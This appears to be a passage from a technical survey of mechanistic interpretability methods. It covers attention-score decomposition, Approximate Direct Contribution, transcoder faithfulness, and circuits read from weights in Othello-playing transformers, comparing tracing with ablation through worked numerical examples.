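A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), with m running over all tokens up to i

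The score involves the stream at two tokens, so we have to replace both with sums of features. Multiplying out gives

s_ij = Σ_k Σ_l f_ki f_lj (W_Q d_k) · (W_K d_l) / (σ_i σ_j √w) + remaining terms

Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one at each token. As with the OV circuit, only the activations and the σ depend on the input, and the dot product depends only on weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also writes out the terms that involve constants, which pair each query-side feature with the key-side constant, the query-side constant with each key-side feature, and the two constants with each other. The position vectors and reconstruction errors add more pairs.

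A pair's contribution can't be divided between its two features. If the features have activations of 2 and 3, all the σ are 1 and their weight is 0.5 after scaling, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature lowers the score by the full 3. The number of pairs also grows quickly. If two tokens each have 300 active features, there are 90,000 pairs for every head, so researchers usually look only at the pairs with the largest contributions. Neuronpedia's graphs, described in the previous section, partly address this by also listing marginal contributors, which are single features on the query or key side.

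He and colleagues applied this decomposition to head 0 of layer 1, which attends to the opponent's moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found such heads in the original Othello-GPT, but had not shown how they pick out the right tokens. He and colleagues examined a large attention score from token 14 to token 13. On the key side, the most important components were the position vector of token 13 and the features L0M847 and L0A659, all of which indicate that White made that move. On the query side, they were the position vector of token 14 and the feature L0A195, which indicate a move by Black. The score is high because the query indicates a move by Black and the key indicates a move by White.

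Players in Othello normally alternate, so a head can find most of the opponent's moves by attending to tokens an odd number of places back. After a forced pass, a head that relied on position alone would read from the wrong player's moves, and if it also exchanged "mine" and "theirs", it would copy false information about the board. The colour features might correct for a pass, but testing this would require games with passes, because decomposing one ordinary attention score can't show whether they do.

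The example also doesn't complete the circuit for L2A474, which depends on heads 2 and 5 of layer 2. He and colleagues decomposed the score of a different head in an earlier layer, though similar colour features may well direct heads 2 and 5.

### What a single score leaves out

Because of the softmax, a token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1. Their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the lower score rises to 3, both weights become 0.5. Attention to the first token falls by almost half, even though its score and the feature pairs that contribute to it have not changed.

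Conversely, a pair of features that adds 5 to every token's score would be near the top of the list for each token but have no effect on the attention, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The terms that combine a query-side feature with the key-side constant also have no effect if that constant is the same at every token.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they decompose scores one at a time and don't explain why some are higher than others. For head 0 of layer 1, they would also have to show that the score from token 14 to token 12, one of Black's own moves, is lower, and identify the pairs that make it lower. Colour seems a likely reason, but it can't explain why the head might prefer token 13 to token 11, since White made both moves.

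### Later work on attention in feature circuits

Researchers sometimes have to explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues, who also hold attention patterns fixed, found many prompts for which this made their graphs essentially useless. In one, "Aunt Sally" appears early in the text, and when "Aunt" appears again, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part.

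Ge and colleagues had described a way to include this step. They trace an output back through the OV circuits and transcoders, choose the attention scores that matter most, decompose those scores into feature pairs, and then trace the paired features back as well. In one text, GPT-2 has to complete a second "Web" as "WebM". Features for "M" at the earlier occurrence supply most of the activation of the feature that predicts "M". The relevant attention score comes mainly from a "Web" feature at the current token and a feature at the earlier "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web".

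Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a similar decomposition to Anthropic's attribution graphs. They calculated how much of each connection between two features passes through each attention head, then listed the feature pairs that contribute to the attention scores of the heads that carry the most.

The first of these steps is difficult with transcoders alone. If two transcoder features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. One remedy, used by He and colleagues, is to put a dictionary on every attention output so that each connection crosses only one attention layer. Kamath and colleagues tried this but found that too much of the result came from reconstruction errors, so they placed dictionaries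 on the residual stream of every layer instead. This also limits each connection to one attention layer, but it makes attributions through the MLP layers nonlinear again.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the pairs suggest that the important heads combine two searches, one for any name and another for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath et al. tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", only within the QK circuits of those heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. He et al. report no comparable test of the colour pairs in Othello.

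Some of the feature pairs that Kamath and colleagues found have opposite effects in different heads. When Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of heads that promote "yes" and lowers those of heads that promote "no". The pair "red" and "banana" has the reverse effect. Changing the colour features in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no".

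Competition between tokens remains a problem for this method. Kamath and colleagues calculate positive and negative contributions to every token's score, which provides the information needed to compare tokens. But they have to find the comparisons that matter by hand.

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse, then decomposes the attention scores into features. In chess, Lin and colleagues do not use a QK decomposition. A Lorsa unit's activation already combines query, key and value, and they find connections between units by changing features and rerunning the model.

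Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) treat the softmax most directly, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For each candidate on the query side, they calculate what it adds to the scores of all the tokens at once. They then rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax and remove them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. A candidate that raises every score equally has no effect on the weight, so it ranks low. The procedure takes a single run of the model.

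An earlier version of the method used a linear substitute for the softmax and produced much larger circuits. For GPT-2 Small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", the average circuit shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. Using the softmax may not explain the whole reduction, because Franco and colleagues also defined the candidates more narrowly in the new version.

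Each of their candidate signals is the part of one component's output that lies along one singular vector of a head's QK matrix, a direction to which that head is sensitive, rather than a dictionary feature. By their statistical test, 63% of these signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The ranking should also work for dictionary features, because a query-side feature adds a known amount to every score too. For the Othello head that attends to the opponent's moves, this would show whether the colour pairs that dominate the score from token 14 to token 13 also make the head attend more to White's moves than to Black's.

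## Tracing features through MLP layers

At move 8 of the game in the previous section, an attention head copied the new colour of c-3 from feature L1M379, which is active because White has just flipped that disc. L1M379 comes from an MLP layer, so we have to trace it through that layer to find out how the network detected the flip. An attention layer becomes linear once we hold its attention weights fixed. He and colleagues treat an MLP layer in a similar way, by holding fixed how far each neuron is switched on. Fixing attention weights leaves unexplained why a head read from a particular move. Fixing the neurons leaves more unexplained, because it doesn't show why they are on, which in a logical AND is most of the computation.

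### Why credit has no unique division

In a linear layer, an input adds the same amount whatever the other inputs are, so its share of the output is well defined. This is not true of a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is 1 if one disc is in place, b is 1 if another disc is in place, and each is 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 when both discs are in place and 0 otherwise, so the amount each disc adds depends on whether the other is there.

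If we measure a's share of the output by removing a, it gets the full 1. So does b, so the shares add up to 2. If we instead start with neither input and add them one at a time, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, and averaging over both orders gives each a half. These are correct answers to slightly different questions, and the neuron's weights don't determine which to use, so any method for tracing through neurons has to adopt a rule for assigning shares.

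### Approximate Direct Contribution

The rule that He and colleagues adopt, Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC), relies on a property of the common activation functions. Each equals its input times a gate:

φ(z) = z · g(z)

For ReLU, the gate is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For GELU and SiLU, it rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. ADC holds each gate fixed at its value in the run and linearly splits the z that the gate multiplies.

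Suppose neuron n reads the layer's input x with weights w_n and bias b_n, so that z_n = w_n · x + b_n, and writes along the direction o_n. The layer's output is then

MLP(x) = Σ_n g_n z_n o_n + b_out

As with attention, x = (1/σ)(Σ_k f_k d_k + r), with σ fixed and r standing for everything outside the features. Taking the dot product of the output with e_Y, the encoder row of a downstream feature Y, gives Y's activation before its final ReLU:

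activation of Y = Σ_k ADC_k + (the same expression for r) + bias terms

ADC_k = (f_k / σ) Σ_n g_n (e_Y · o_n)(w_n · d_k)

The bias terms are Σ_n g_n b_n (e_Y · o_n) + e_Y · b_out + b_Y. The sum is exact because every gate has its actual value, so the features' shares add up to Y's activation apart from the biases and r. A share only approximates the effect of changing feature k, because that change would also change the gates. Each share is a sum over neurons, so researchers can also see which neurons contribute to it.

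For ReLU, the gate equals the slope of the function, so ADC is the same as multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient. For the smoother functions, the two differ. At z = 1, GELU's output and gate are both 0.84, but its slope is 1.08, so shares based on the gradient would add up to more than the neuron's output. ADC shares add up to the correct total, but a share can have the wrong sign. For example, a feature that raises z from −2 to −1 lowers GELU's output from −0.05 to −0.16, but its ADC share is +0.16.

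Researchers now use much the same rule on language models. *RelP* (Jafari, 2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, with rules designed to conserve credit or reduce noise as credit passes back through the layers. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The version of RelP in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) freezes the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, which is ADC's gate. In MLP layers that multiply two signals together, it also halves the credit to each signal, since a product of 2 and 3 would otherwise give 6 to both. RelP combines several rules, so the frozen gate may not account for the whole improvement. In Othello, ADC and activation patching agree on many of the top contributors,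 but not all.

### An AND and an OR in numbers

ReLU(a + b + c − 2) computes the AND of three inputs. When all three are present, z is 1 and the gate is open. ADC gives each input a credit of 1 and the constant a credit of −2, which add up to the output of 1. The equal credit is reasonable, and removing any one input would lower the output by 1. But removing two would also lower it by only 1, although their credits add up to 2. If only c is missing, the gate is shut and all the credits are 0, so ADC doesn't identify c as the missing input.

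Computing legal moves in Othello also requires ORs, because a move is legal if it outflanks discs in any one of eight directions. A network can build an OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 0 if both inputs are 0 and 1 if either input is 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a toy transformer with this gate. None of the three circuit-finding methods tested on it identified both inputs.

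When only a is present, the sum inside the ReLU is 0, so the gate is closed and the output is 1. ADC attributes all of this output to the constant, although removing a would open the gate and reduce the output to 0. When both inputs are present, removing either one alone does not change the output, so a researcher who removes inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

| Case | ADC credit for a | Credit for constants | Effect of removing a | Effect of adding a to an empty start |
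|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, all three present | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| OR, only a present | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| OR, a and b present | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The last column suggests a way around the problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising, which damages one component in a normal run, from denoising, which restores one component in a damaged run. Noising finds both inputs of an AND, and denoising finds both inputs of an OR. He et al.'s claim that patching, like ADC, cannot in theory identify both inputs of an OR is therefore true only of noising. Denoising can miss an input of an AND. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a greedy search that restores the inputs of an AND one after another can discard the first and keep only the second.

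The credit ADC assigns for the OR can also change abruptly. If a has a strength of 0.9 and b is absent, the gate is still open and a gets a credit of 0.9. At a strength of 1, the gate closes and a's credit drops to 0, even though a is then enough to satisfy the OR on its own.

The credit also depends on how the network builds the gate. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) also computes OR. In this version, a gets the full credit of 1 when only a is present. When both are present, each input's credit from the first neuron cancels its credit from the second, and the constant again gets all the credit. A bias can therefore be at the top of an ADC list even when an upstream feature determined the outcome.

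### How layer 1 detects a flipped disc

He et al. applied ADC to L1M379 at move 8. The three largest contributions come from features in the attention output of layer 0, one for each of the last three moves.

| Move | Player | Square | Label at move 8 | Part in the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | White | d-2 | Mine | Far end of the row |
| 7 | Black | c-3 | Theirs | Disc that White turns over |
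| 8 | White | b-4 | Mine | Disc just played |

(The paper is inconsistent about these squares, and one caption puts them a column lower, at d-1, c-2 and b-3. The table follows the paper's numbered board, where the three squares lie on a diagonal.)

An MLP layer processes each token separately, so attention in layer 0 must already have brought information about the two earlier moves to the token for move 8. The MLP also needs the discs' colours, because the middle disc flips only in a white-black-white row. He et al. conclude that the attention heads supply the colours too, because head 7 alone activates two of the three features, while the third is L0A629, the earlier example of attention superposition. This evidence shows which heads produce the features, but only indirectly supports the claim that they encode colour.

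According to He et al., the MLP in layer 1 then performs an AND: if b-4 is mine, c-3 is theirs and d-2 is mine, c-3 has just flipped. This reading is plausible and matches the rules exactly, but the ranking alone doesn't establish it, because a feature that added up its three inputs could have the same top contributors. ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is an AND because the −2 keeps the output at 0 unless all three inputs are present. Confirming the AND would require showing that L1M379 loses this part of its activation when one of the discs is missing or has the other colour, and He et al. don't describe such a test.

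The example is also an easy one. All three discs still had the colour of the player who placed them, so the network could work out the flip from the moves alone. In the opening C4, C3 described earlier, the disc that White turns over on D4 was there from the start and had already flipped once. Its colour isn't in the list of who played where, and a circuit for that flip would need a further step. The same gap exists within L1M379, which represents d-4 as "mine" as well as c-3. Since d-4 is one of the four starting squares, no move there exists for attention to retrieve, and the three contributors leave that half of the feature unexplained. (Neurons offer another way to study flips, since some of them seem to implement single flip rules.)

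### When the biases take the credit

ADC is much less useful for L4M319, a feature in the MLP output of layer 4. The main contributors are the decoder biases of the dictionaries for the layer 4 attention output and the layer 3 MLP output. A dictionary adds the same decoder bias to every reconstruction, so the bias can't explain why the feature is active in some board positions and not others.

He et al. suspect that a neuron here implements the kind of OR described above. An upstream feature can raise Y by exciting neurons that increase Y or by inhibiting neurons that decrease it. ADC captures the first effect, but it captures the second only while the inhibited neuron's gate is partly open. Once the gate is fully shut, ADC assigns no contribution to the feature that shut it.

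This could well be what happens in L4M319, but it doesn't explain the large shares of the decoder biases. A shut neuron passes no credit to the biases either, so their shares must come through open neurons. In the OR, the biases would then drive open neurons that supply the constant 1, and the features would shut a neuron that otherwise subtracts it. Alternatively, the biases may have absorbed something that is true of nearly every position. Testing the first explanation would require finding the shut neuron and the features that shut it.

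The failure seems to be uncommon. He et al. report that most MLP features have an interpretable decomposition in which the decoder biases contribute little. They argue that this is to be expected because inhibition can only stop neurons from lowering Y, so without excitation Y could never rise above a limit set by the biases.

### Edges between transcoder features

With ADC, the weight linking two features is a sum over all the layer's neurons, and it changes whenever a gate changes. A transcoder removes those neurons from the path. The contribution of upstream feature k to transcoder feature j is then the product given earlier, (f_k / σ)(e_j · d_k), where e_j · d_k is the same for every input.

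Dunefsky and colleagues derive this by assuming that feature j is active, so its ReLU changes nothing, and that the transcoders of earlier layers closely reproduce those layers' outputs. To find a circuit, they start from one feature, keep its largest contributors, and repeat this for each contributor.

In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge is likewise the source feature's activation times a weight. The weight adds up all the linear paths between the two features, including those through attention heads, with attention patterns and normalisation held fixed. The edges into a feature, including those from token embeddings and error nodes, sum to its activation before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graphs, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

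Suppose a transcoder feature implements the three-input AND above, and c is missing. ADC multiplies every contribution by a gate of zero, so it returns only zeros. The transcoder's sum can still be computed when the feature is inactive, as 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0, and its terms show that c is absent.

To use this, the researcher has to know which inactive feature to examine, because attribution graphs normally show only active ones. Ameisen et al. came across this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names normally suppress features for "can't answer". They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An Othello researcher who wants to know why a move is illegal would have to add the inactive legality feature to the graph by hand.

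A transcoder's graph can also fail to show an OR. Suppose the transcoder learns a feature for "neither a nor b", which subtracts from a constant. When a is present, that feature is inactive, so it has no edge in the graph. But if a and b are rare, the "neither" feature would be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training might instead favour features that are active when a or b is present, even if the layer's neurons work by subtraction. The resulting circuit would be easier to read than the ADC list but would describe a mechanism the model doesn't use.

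### The errors a transcoder introduces

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for an 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Some individual cases were much worse than these averages. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

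The other risk mentioned earlier, that a transcoder matches the output by the wrong mechanism, doesn't show up in error nodes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on varied data recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. The feature has the form ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b), which is the AND gate above when λ = 1 and b = 2. A trace on that input would show an AND of three inputs, even though the network processes each input separately.

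The two mechanisms produce the same output, but their outputs would respond differently to small changes in the input. The difference shows up in a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of these responses. Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians to the training, and the special feature disappeared, although some of the other features were still slightly inaccurate.

For a ReLU layer, ADC passes each upstream feature through the layer's true Jacobian, whereas a transcoder substitutes its own. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the two Jacobians in one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost all of the agreement came from transcoder features that nearly copy a single neuron. Those features alone gave a similarity of about 0.3, while the rest gave about 0.05.

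This is a serious problem for transcoder edges, though 1 may not be the right target. Olah expects superposition to add many small responses to the true Jacobian, and a good transcoder should ignore these responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only small changes, and they used language models. The figure could be quite different for a small Othello network. Some researchers have returned to tracing neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

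Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps, because their features can write to many later layers at once. For a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues' ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter path made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit, where the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. In Othello, a cross-layer transcoder might connect the moves directly to the legality features and leave out the flips in between.

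## Reading a circuit from the weights alone

Each edge between transcoder features combines an activation, which changes from game to game, with a weight, which stays fixed and measures how much two feature directions overlap. If we keep only the weights, we get a table of connections between features that applies to every input.

Suppose A1 is legal in one game because of the discs in its column. The graph for that game has no edge from a feature for the discs in A1's row, because that feature is inactive. The weights include both connections, as well as those of the inactive features needed to explain why a move is illegal. Tracing many games and combining the results would also give a general picture, but it would take much more computation. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) avoids this computation for vision transformers by reading circuits directly from the weights of cross-layer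 transcoders. However, a weight shows only that one feature could affect another, and the two may never be active together.

### A small Othello model with twelve dictionaries

An independent researcher tried this approach on a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6×6 board. The model has three layers, a width of 128 and 600,000 parameters, and its top prediction is legal 99.3% of the time. The researcher estimates that the compute needed to run such a model grows with roughly the sixth power of the board's side length, so using a 6×6 board instead of an 8×8 one reduces compute by about 80%.

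Each layer has four dictionaries. One is a sparse autoencoder for the attention heads' outputs, before the output matrix combines them. The other three are transcoders, one for the MLP and one for each of the two LayerNorm steps. Each of the twelve dictionaries recovered at least 94% of the loss, a measure of how much of the model's predictive performance remains when a dictionary replaces the original computation.

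He et al. held LayerNorm's standard deviation at its value in the run they were explaining, but a graph built from weights alone has no run to take that value from. The researcher therefore took the unusual step of training transcoders for LayerNorm, which predict the normalised stream from the unnormalised one. They make no strong claim that this is sound, only that it seemed to make feature directions more similar across layers. This method also adds an approximation before every attention and MLP layer, and the graph has no error nodes to show what the approximations miss.

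### The relevance score

The researcher scored each connection by its "relevance", which depends on the type of the downstream feature. Below, f is the downstream feature, u is the upstream one, and e and d are encoder and decoder vectors, as before.

| Downstream feature f | Possible upstream features u | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Embeddings and all earlier attention and MLP features | e_f · d_u, with attention features first passed through W_O |
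| MLP | Features of the LayerNorm just before it | e_f · d_u |
| Attention, one head at a time | Features of the LayerNorm just before it | d_f · (d_u W_V) |

For MLP features, both vectors have length 1, so relevance is a cosine between −1 and 1. Attention features use d_f instead of e_f because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. Their score measures how closely the value vector produced by u matches the part of the head's output that f represents.

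The researcher grew each tree from a move's output vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises the move's score. At each LayerNorm or MLP feature, they followed the strongest positive and the strongest negative connection, and at each attention feature they followed the two strongest positive ones, until they reached the embeddings.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 gives higher relevance to connections into features that read only one upstream feature. If a feature reads k upstream features equally, and their directions are at right angles, each has a relevance of at most 1/√k. This limit is 1 for a feature that passes on a single input and 0.58 for one that combines three. The researcher noticed a difference of this kind and suggested that relevance might measure how specialised a feature's computation is. Because of the scaling, though, the connection with the highest relevance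 need not be the most important step in the computation.

The score also ignores the encoder's constant, so a tree can show which features are combined but not whether they form an AND or an OR.

### The tree for A1

The corner A1 can be legal along its column, its row or its diagonal. The table lists the main features that the researcher found by tracing back from A1's output vector. (Layers count from 0, and letters stand for columns.)

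| Feature | Location | Typical board when active | Effect in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 683 | MLP, layer 2 | A1 is legal, but not at the final move | Lowers A1's score |
| 256 | Second LayerNorm, layer 2 | A1 is legal | Activates 683 |
| 145 | MLP, layer 1 | A1 empty, A2 theirs, A3 mine | Activates 256 |
| 154 | MLP, layer 1 | The same pattern on A1, B1, C1 | Activates 256 |
| 759 | MLP, layer 1 | A1 is occupied | Inhibits 256 |
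| 416, head 6 | Attention, layer 0 | A1 is occupied | Inhibits 256 |

Only the connections come from the weights. To label the features, the researcher ran the model on sample games and averaged the boards on which each feature was active, counting stronger activations more heavily.

The circuit follows the rules closely. Features 145 and 154 each represent one complete line that makes A1 legal, and they are about equally relevant to feature 256, as the symmetry of the board would suggest. One level further down, three upstream features supply the evidence for the A1-A2-A3 line, and the researcher could keep breaking the pattern into simpler ones all the way to the embeddings. A feature in the first attention layer can show that A1 is occupied, which makes sense because a square is occupied if someone has played there or it is one of the starting four, so identifying occupied squares doesn't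 require working out any flips. In a larger 6×6 model, with eight layers and 6 million parameters, a linear probe could read which squares were empty almost perfectly after the first attention layer.

The researcher calls feature 256 a union because it is active on boards where A1 is legal in general. This is hard to interpret because the feature's nonlinear step belongs to the transcoder that replaced LayerNorm. LayerNorm itself recentres and rescales the stream, and it can't compute an OR. A simpler possibility is that the two line features already write partly along a common direction for "A1 is legal", and feature 256 reads their sum. The model would then have a stronger signal when A1 is legal along two lines than along one, whereas a strict OR would give the same signal in both cases.

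### A feature that lowers the score of a legal move

The path with the highest relevance in this tree leads to feature 683, which makes A1 less likely. The feature is active on boards where A1 is legal, yet it writes in almost exactly the opposite direction to A1's output vector. The researcher found similar features for other squares. Each had a cosine similarity below −0.95 with its move's output vector, was active mostly on boards where the move was legal, and was never active when the model had to predict the final move.

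The researcher hypothesizes that these features even out the probabilities of legal moves. The best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and in the middle of the game there are usually several. Suppose three moves are legal and have scores of 6, 5 and 5. Ignoring the illegal moves, their probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%. If an inhibitory feature lowers the first score by 1, each move's probability becomes a third. The hypothesis would fit with feature 256 being a sum, because moves that are legal along several lines would otherwise score too high. It also fits with the features being inactive at the final move, when only one move is legal.

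To do this, the model would need a rough estimate of how many moves are legal. The researcher suggests that the model might count them, but thinks it more likely learned typical numbers for each stage of the game.

The feature could also be correcting scores that are too high on boards where the move is illegal. The researcher's criterion allows for many such boards, since it only required the move to be legal in more than half of the cases where the feature is active. Subtracting the same amount from the score of every legal move would leave the ratios between their probabilities unchanged and shift probability towards illegal moves. So if feature 683 evens out the probabilities of legal moves, it should subtract more when A1's score would otherwise be above those of the other legal moves. A good first test would be to measure its activation on such boards. Switching it off should then make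 the probabilities less even.

The feature probably isn't unique to this small model. Nanda had noticed that the last MLP layer of the original Othello-GPT seemed to lower the score of a particular move, and feature 683 is also in its model's last MLP layer.

### When overlap is misleading

Some connections in the weights are accidental, because superposition can create nonzero weights between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and suggest they may be the main obstacle to reading a whole model's circuits.

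In the small Othello model's 128 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.09, and the largest among a thousand such pairs is about 0.3. An inhibitory feature with a cosine of −0.95 is far outside this range. But A1 has twelve possible line patterns on a 6×6 board (three directions, each with one to four of the opponent's discs), and a union feature that read all twelve equally would have a relevance of at most 0.29 to each. Real connections could therefore be as weak as accidental ones, though this comparison is only a rough guide because trained directions aren't random.

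Directions can also overlap because the facts they represent tend to occur together. In the larger 6×6 model, A1's output vector overlaps with the probe directions for "A1 is empty", "B2 is theirs" and "C3 is mine", all of which are more likely when A1 is legal. A neuron that raises A1's score therefore also writes slightly along the directions for those discs, even if A1 is legal along a different line. A later feature that reads the disc on B2 would appear to depend on that neuron.

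Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how much interference weights matter in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded the model into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, then estimated each weight's effect on the model's predictions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were sensible. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, a far better result than removing the smallest weights.

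A tree can be misleading even when its strongest connections are real, as one of their features shows. The feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Position also affects the feature through attention, and this effect nearly cancels the direct one. The weights that matter are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature off when attention would otherwise activate it. A tree that followed the strongest positive and negative connections would include one of these inhibitory weights, but also a position that has almost no net effect.

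Weights can still be informative. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. From the weights, they identified which first-layer features connect most strongly, through one attention head, to the features that determine the year. These were features for two-digit numbers, even though only about 100 of the model's 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

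### Checking the connections against activations

The Othello researcher used co-activation counts as well as relevance. These counts give the probability that one feature is active when another is. If the A1-A2-A3 feature is active mostly on boards where the union feature is also active, their connection is less likely to be accidental. The check is sensible, but two features can also be active together because both depend on a third.

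Co-activation is of little use for inhibition. A common correction, expected residual attribution, multiplies the weight from feature i to feature j by the average activation of i on inputs where j is active, counting all other inputs as zero:

ERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)]

Here V is the weight, a is the activation, and the last factor is 1 when j is active and 0 otherwise. If "A1 is occupied" always switches off "A1 is legal", the two are never active together and the score is exactly 0, however strong the inhibition. Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the downstream feature's activation would have been without the weight. For A1, such a calculation could show whether features 759 and 416 have any effect. They may not, because the two line features already require A1 to be empty and should be inactive whenever it is occupied.

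In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use a stricter method for language models. They keep a connection only if its strength is at least three standard deviations from the average, then run the model on the tokens it points to and check whether they activate the feature. The A1 tree has no such threshold, so it includes the strongest connections to each feature even if none is an outlier. The token check would be harder to adapt to Othello, because it tests tokens in isolation and a single move gives little information about the board. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also warn that weights alone can mislead when a feature depends on context. An Othello version could test whole boards instead, for example by changing A3 from "mine" to "theirs" and checking that feature 145 switches off.

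### What the tree leaves out

The relevance score for attention covers only what a head would copy, so a connection through a head doesn't show whether the head ever attends to a token where the upstream feature is active. In Othello, the meaning of a copied feature can depend on which move it comes from, since "A2 is theirs" at one move becomes "A2 is mine" at the next if nobody flips the disc. Following only positive connections through attention also misses heads that copy evidence against the downstream feature, such as the outdated colour of a disc.

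The weights contain information about where a head attends. In the larger 6×6 model, one head's QK weights favour the token for the move D5 or, if nobody has played D5, the first token of the game. Its OV weights then write "D5 is occupied" in the first case and "D5 is empty" in the second. This is a complete account of a simple head, but the expected pattern appeared only after the direction for the first token was scaled up tenfold, and there was no direct check that this was the right amount.

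The tree is also much smaller than the computation because it keeps only one or two connections in each direction. The expanded view of feature 256 shows two of A1's twelve line patterns. The diagonal could be the next strongest connection, or the model could handle it through a different feature, but the tree doesn't show which.

The researcher left interventions to future work, so the tree for A1 remains a hypothesis about what the model does. Extending the tree to the whole model may also be difficult. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained transcoders on a six-layer model of 6×6 Othello and tested whether simple rules about the game could predict when each feature was active. The rules predicted this almost perfectly for 58.1% of features in the first layer but only 1.8% in the last. Zhang confirmed by intervention that some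 individual features affect the model's predictions, but regards tracing complete circuits in that model as an open problem, because understanding a circuit requires understanding its features.

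## Tracing compared with ablation

Neither the A1 tree nor the circuits around d-3 were tested by ablation, which means removing a feature to see what changes, and this is a weakness of both. He et al. offer tracing as an alternative to ablation and compare it with two kinds, causal patching and direct patching. The three methods can give different results for the same pair of features.

### One pair of features, three results

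L0A629 is one of the three attention features behind the flip of c-3, and L1M379 is the MLP feature that registers the flip. The MLP of layer 0 and the attention heads of layer 1 lie between them.

In causal patching, a researcher subtracts L0A629 from the residual stream where it first enters and reruns everything after that point, so the outputs of the components in between can change. In direct patching, the researcher subtracts it only from the input to the layer 1 MLP and leaves every other component's output unchanged. In tracing, the researcher calculates the feature's share from the ordinary run, without subtracting anything.

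Suppose that L1M379 depends on one neuron, which computes ReLU(u + v − 1). The input u from L0A629 is 2, and the remaining input v is 0.5, so the activation is 1.5. Suppose also that a head in layer 1 writes an extra 1 in the same direction whenever L0A629 is missing. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Procedure | Calculation | Result for L0A629 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, gate held open | Contributes 2 |
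| Direct patching | ReLU(0 + 0.5 − 1) = 0 | Removal lowers the activation by 1.5 |
| Causal patching | ReLU(1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.5 | Removal lowers the activation by 1 |

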